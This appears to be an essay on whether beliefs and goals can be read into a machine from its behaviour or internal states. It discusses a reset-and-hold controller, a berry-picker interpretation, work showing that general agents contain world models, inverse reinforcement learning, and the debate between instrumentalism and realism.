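One half of the proof constructs a test for any given deterministic policy. As long as the agent acts as that policy would, each step of the test returns a random observation and has a 3/4 probability of success. After the first deviation, success never occurs. An agent that follows the policy forever succeeds with probability 1, and any other policy has some chance of failing.

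The reset-and-hold controller gives a first example. Its test attributes to it the belief that observations are fair coin flips and that the world rewards only behaviour exactly like its own. To see that a rival does worse, take the reset-based controller, which decides whether to hold a second time from the report at the reset. The two controllers first differ at the third action, if the first two reports disagree, which has probability 1/2. Three signals have gone out by then, and all three are "nothing" with probability 1/64. If the reports agree, the comparison starts again after three steps (two 1s) or two steps (two 0s). The rival's probability f of never succeeding therefore satisfies

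f = 1/2 × 1/64 + 1/4 × f/64 + 1/4 × f/16,

which gives f = 2/251, or 0.8%. The original controller's failure probability is 0.

A policy that flips a coin at some point cannot be the only optimal one if the class of allowed policies also contains those that replace the flip with a fixed choice. Its success probability is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. A random policy can be uniquely optimal when the class lacks these alternatives. For example, a driver with no memory who wants to take the second of many identical exits must leave at every exit with the same probability p. The chance of success is (1 − p)p, which is highest only at p = 1/2.

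Without such limits, the stricter standard separates deterministic systems from random ones and has little to do with agency. For example, a machine that always does the same thing meets the standard. McGregor and colleagues therefore question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask for more than matching behaviour. They take a machine with known internal states and look for a POMDP, including a reward for each hidden state and action, that the machine can be read as solving. An interpretation map ψ assigns to each machine state m a belief ψ(h | m) about the hidden state h. If ω(m) is the machine's action, i the next input and m′ the next machine state, the map has to satisfy two conditions:

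ψ(h′ | m′) = (1/Z) Σ P(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m)

ω(m) = the best action given the belief ψ(m)

The first condition is the usual Bayesian belief update, with the sum over h and Z again as the normalising constant. The second condition is that the machine always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less. An input that the POMDP rules out imposes no condition.

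The hidden states and rewards need not exist anywhere in the physical world. Biehl and Virgo require a machine's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct, so a machine that reasons perfectly from a false model can still meet their definition. They use a textbook POMDP with a known solution to confirm that such machines exist. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of one hidden state, and its action changes when that number crosses 0.1188. The definition covers only exact Bayesian updating and outputs determined by the machine's state, so it excludes agents that reason approximately.

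The reset-and-hold controller is a machine of this kind, but it cannot be interpreted as holding correct beliefs about the hidden bit. It moves from α to β whatever the sensor reports at the reset, so β can stand for only one belief. In the environment that Baltieri and colleagues describe, with a sensor error of 0.1, the probability p that the bit is 1 should be 0.9 after one report and 0.1 after the other.

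A longer memory would not help. Suppose the controller kept track of p but acted as before, and its reward depended only on the bit and the action. The value of resetting is linear in p, because a reset erases the past. The value of holding is convex in p, because information about the bit may be useful later. The value of holding minus the value of resetting is therefore also convex. The controller sometimes holds and sometimes resets at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so if both choices are optimal, this difference must be zero at all three. A convex curve with three zeros is zero between them and cannot be negative beyond them. But the controller also resets at the most extreme beliefs it reaches, 0.012 and 0.9986, so the difference cannot be positive there either. Any goal of this kind that made the controller's behaviour optimal would therefore leave it indifferent between its two actions at every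 step.

### A false belief that fits

A different belief makes all three modes sensible. Under this belief, resetting means walking to a fresh berry bush, and holding means picking. A fresh bush has one or two berries with equal probability. After the first pick, the report is 1 if a second berry remains and 0 if the bush is empty. All other reports are meaningless coin flips. Each berry is worth 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

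The interpretation map then assigns α the belief that the bush is empty, β the belief that it is fresh, and γ the belief that one berry remains. The transitions agree with Bayes' rule. Walking leads to a fresh bush, and so to β, whatever the report. The first pick leads to γ after a 1 and to α after a 0, and the second pick always leads to α.

To check the actions, let V be the value of being at a fresh bush. An empty bush is worth 0.9V, because the picker has to walk first. A bush with one berry left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9V. So

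V = 1 + 0.9 × [½(1 + 0.81V) + ½(0.9V)] = 1.45 + 0.7695V,

which gives V = 6.29. The table compares the two actions in each mode, assuming the controller acts as usual afterwards.

| Mode | Attributed belief | Value of holding | Value of resetting | Controller's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | The bush is empty | 5.10 | 5.66 | Reset |
| β | The bush is fresh | 6.29 | 5.66 | Hold |
| γ | One berry remains | 6.10 | 5.66 | Hold |

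The controller's action is strictly better in every mode. A wrong action leads back to one of the same three beliefs, so these three comparisons are enough to show that the controller is optimal.

The controller can therefore be read both as a berry picker with false beliefs about its sensor and as a system whose only aim is to behave like itself. Both readings fit the same formal framework. The berry story becomes a teleo-environment with this controller as its only optimal policy if each berry has some chance of containing a prize, the season may end at any step, and the goal is to find at least one prize. McGregor and colleagues expect many such attributions to be possible in general, and regard the intentional stance as optional. No record of the controller's behaviour could favour one attribution over another, just as no record can distinguish between mechanisms that behave identically.

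Even if we accept the berry story, we cannot infer the chance of a second berry from the controller's behaviour. The same controller is optimal whether that chance is 1% or 99%, because picking a remaining berry before walking on is always better.

### Agents that succeed at many goals

An analyst who can set and change the agent's goal can learn more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough goals reveals the probabilities that govern its environment.

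Their goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach this state eventually, then that one at the next step", and alternatives joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The competence assumption is that, for every goal of depth up to n,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best policy achieves it),

where δ is the maximum failure rate relative to the best policy. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. The agent must be deterministic.

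Suppose the analyst wants to know the probability P that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The analyst gives the agent a goal that can be met in either of two ways. In the first, the agent begins with one action and then tries a in s ten times, and s′ follows at most k times. In the second, it begins with a different action and makes the same ten tries, and s′ follows more than k times. The agent cannot influence the outcome of a try, so its only important decision is which alternative to pursue, and its first action reveals that choice.

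If P is 0.3, at most two successes in ten tries have a probability of 0.38, and at most three have 0.65. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than k" for k up to 2 and "at most k" from 3 onwards. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, but Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

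For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.15 at n = 21 and 0.05 at n = 201. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it is competent at deep enough goals. An agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not encode one, because its policy places no bound on a transition probability beyond the range from 0 to 1.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the restrictions by letting the agent act at random and see only part of the environment's state. For random agents in a fully visible environment, the analyst checks which first action has a probability above one half. The theorem then requires δ below 1/2 and gives a somewhat weaker bound (0.07 instead of 0.05 for the same P and δ with goals of depth 201). Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough.

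Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption, yet the average error was low and fell roughly as 1/√n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, at least in small environments.

None of this applies to the controller or to any other agent observed on one task. The procedure takes the goal as an input and uses the agent's responses to many different goals, but a log from one task covers only one goal. The analyst also has to know which goal the agent is pursuing. To learn the berry picker's estimate of the chance of a second berry, the analyst would have to offer it a choice such as "at most k of the next ten bushes have two berries" or "more than k do", and the controller has no way to receive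 such an offer.

Even for agents it covers, the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model. Richens and colleagues stress that it does not show that the agent uses one to plan. The recovered model also describes the true environment, which may differ from the agent's own model of it. Recovering the agent's own model requires assuming that the agent is competent by that model's standards, which presupposes that it has one.

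### Fitting rewards and beliefs to behaviour

In the complementary problem, inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst supplies the environment and the observed policy and looks for a reward under which the policy makes sense. Many rewards always fit, including one that is the same for every action. Richens and colleagues note that the reward can be fully determined only from optimal behaviour in several environments, much as their own method needs several goals.

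Inverse rational control, an approach from neuroscience, also lets the agent be wrong about the environment. It assumes that the agent acts rationally given its own model of the task, and estimates the parameters of that model together with the rewards. Both approaches usually allow for errors, for example by assuming

P(action a | belief b) ∝ exp(Q(b, a)/τ),

where Q(b, a) is the value of the action and τ controls how often the agent chooses a worse one.

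If an analyst gave inverse reinforcement learning the true environment and rewards that depend on the hidden bit, the reset-and-hold controller would appear partly random, because it takes different actions at the same p. Inverse rational control could find the berry story and fit every action exactly if the analyst had included that family of models, but it could also fit the trivial story if that was among the candidates.

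Mistakes can make an agent's behavior more informative. With τ = 0.2, a berry picker would choose the wrong action about 6% of the time in α, 4% in β and 10% in γ, because the reward lost through an error differs between modes. These error rates provide information about the size of the rewards and the chance of a second berry that the error-free controller's behavior does not. But the inference depends on the assumed form of the errors. An agent that picks the worst action for one reward is indistinguishable from one that picks the best action for the opposite reward, so some assumption about rationality has to come from outside the data.

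### Useful description or inner structure

Instrumentalists hold that attributing beliefs and goals to an agent is correct if it helps to predict the agent's behaviour, and that there is no further fact about whether the agent "really" has them. Biehl and Virgo describe Dennett's test in similar terms: one should treat a system as an agent if doing so gives better predictions than using its physical laws. The best argument for this view is that we already attribute beliefs and goals to people this way. Someone who knows that a driver wants to reach the airport and believes the motorway is closed can predict her route from almost any starting point without examining her brain. If two drivers would take the same routes in all circumstances, even though their brains were organised differently, saying that only one of them had the belief would not improve any prediction.

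By this standard, the controller is a poor candidate for agency. Its state diagram already predicts every action, so the berry story makes the description longer without improving its predictions. A chess program is a better candidate, because a diagram of its behaviour would be unmanageably large, while "it wants to win and knows the rules" predicts many of its moves. If several attributions fit equally well, they make the same predictions, so this is not a problem for the instrumentalist.

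Realists require one part of the agent to carry the belief, another to carry the goal, and the two to produce the action together. Their best argument is that this separation lets one change without the other. An agent with a separate record of where the berries are could use the same record to avoid them if they turned out to be poisonous. In the controller, mode γ is both the supposed belief that a berry remains and the instruction to hold, so no part of it could keep the belief while the goal changed. Two agents may behave identically on their present task but differ in this respect, and a realist can explain why one of them would adapt.

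Biehl and Virgo's definition falls between the two positions. Unlike a definition based only on behaviour, it constrains the machine's internal states, but the goal is still purely part of the interpretation. Even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it acts on the world. A realist would look for stronger evidence, such as experiments that intervene on beliefs decoded from trained networks, which researchers have begun to run.

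Richens and colleagues object that such evidence risks circularity. They argue that expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone alters its world model already assumes that it has a causal model of the world. The objection is sound when the analyst assumes the adaptation, but an experiment can test whether it occurs. An experimenter could alter the state that supposedly carries a belief, give the agent several different goals, and check whether its actions change for each goal as the altered belief implies. A state that stored only a single instruction would probably fail this test.
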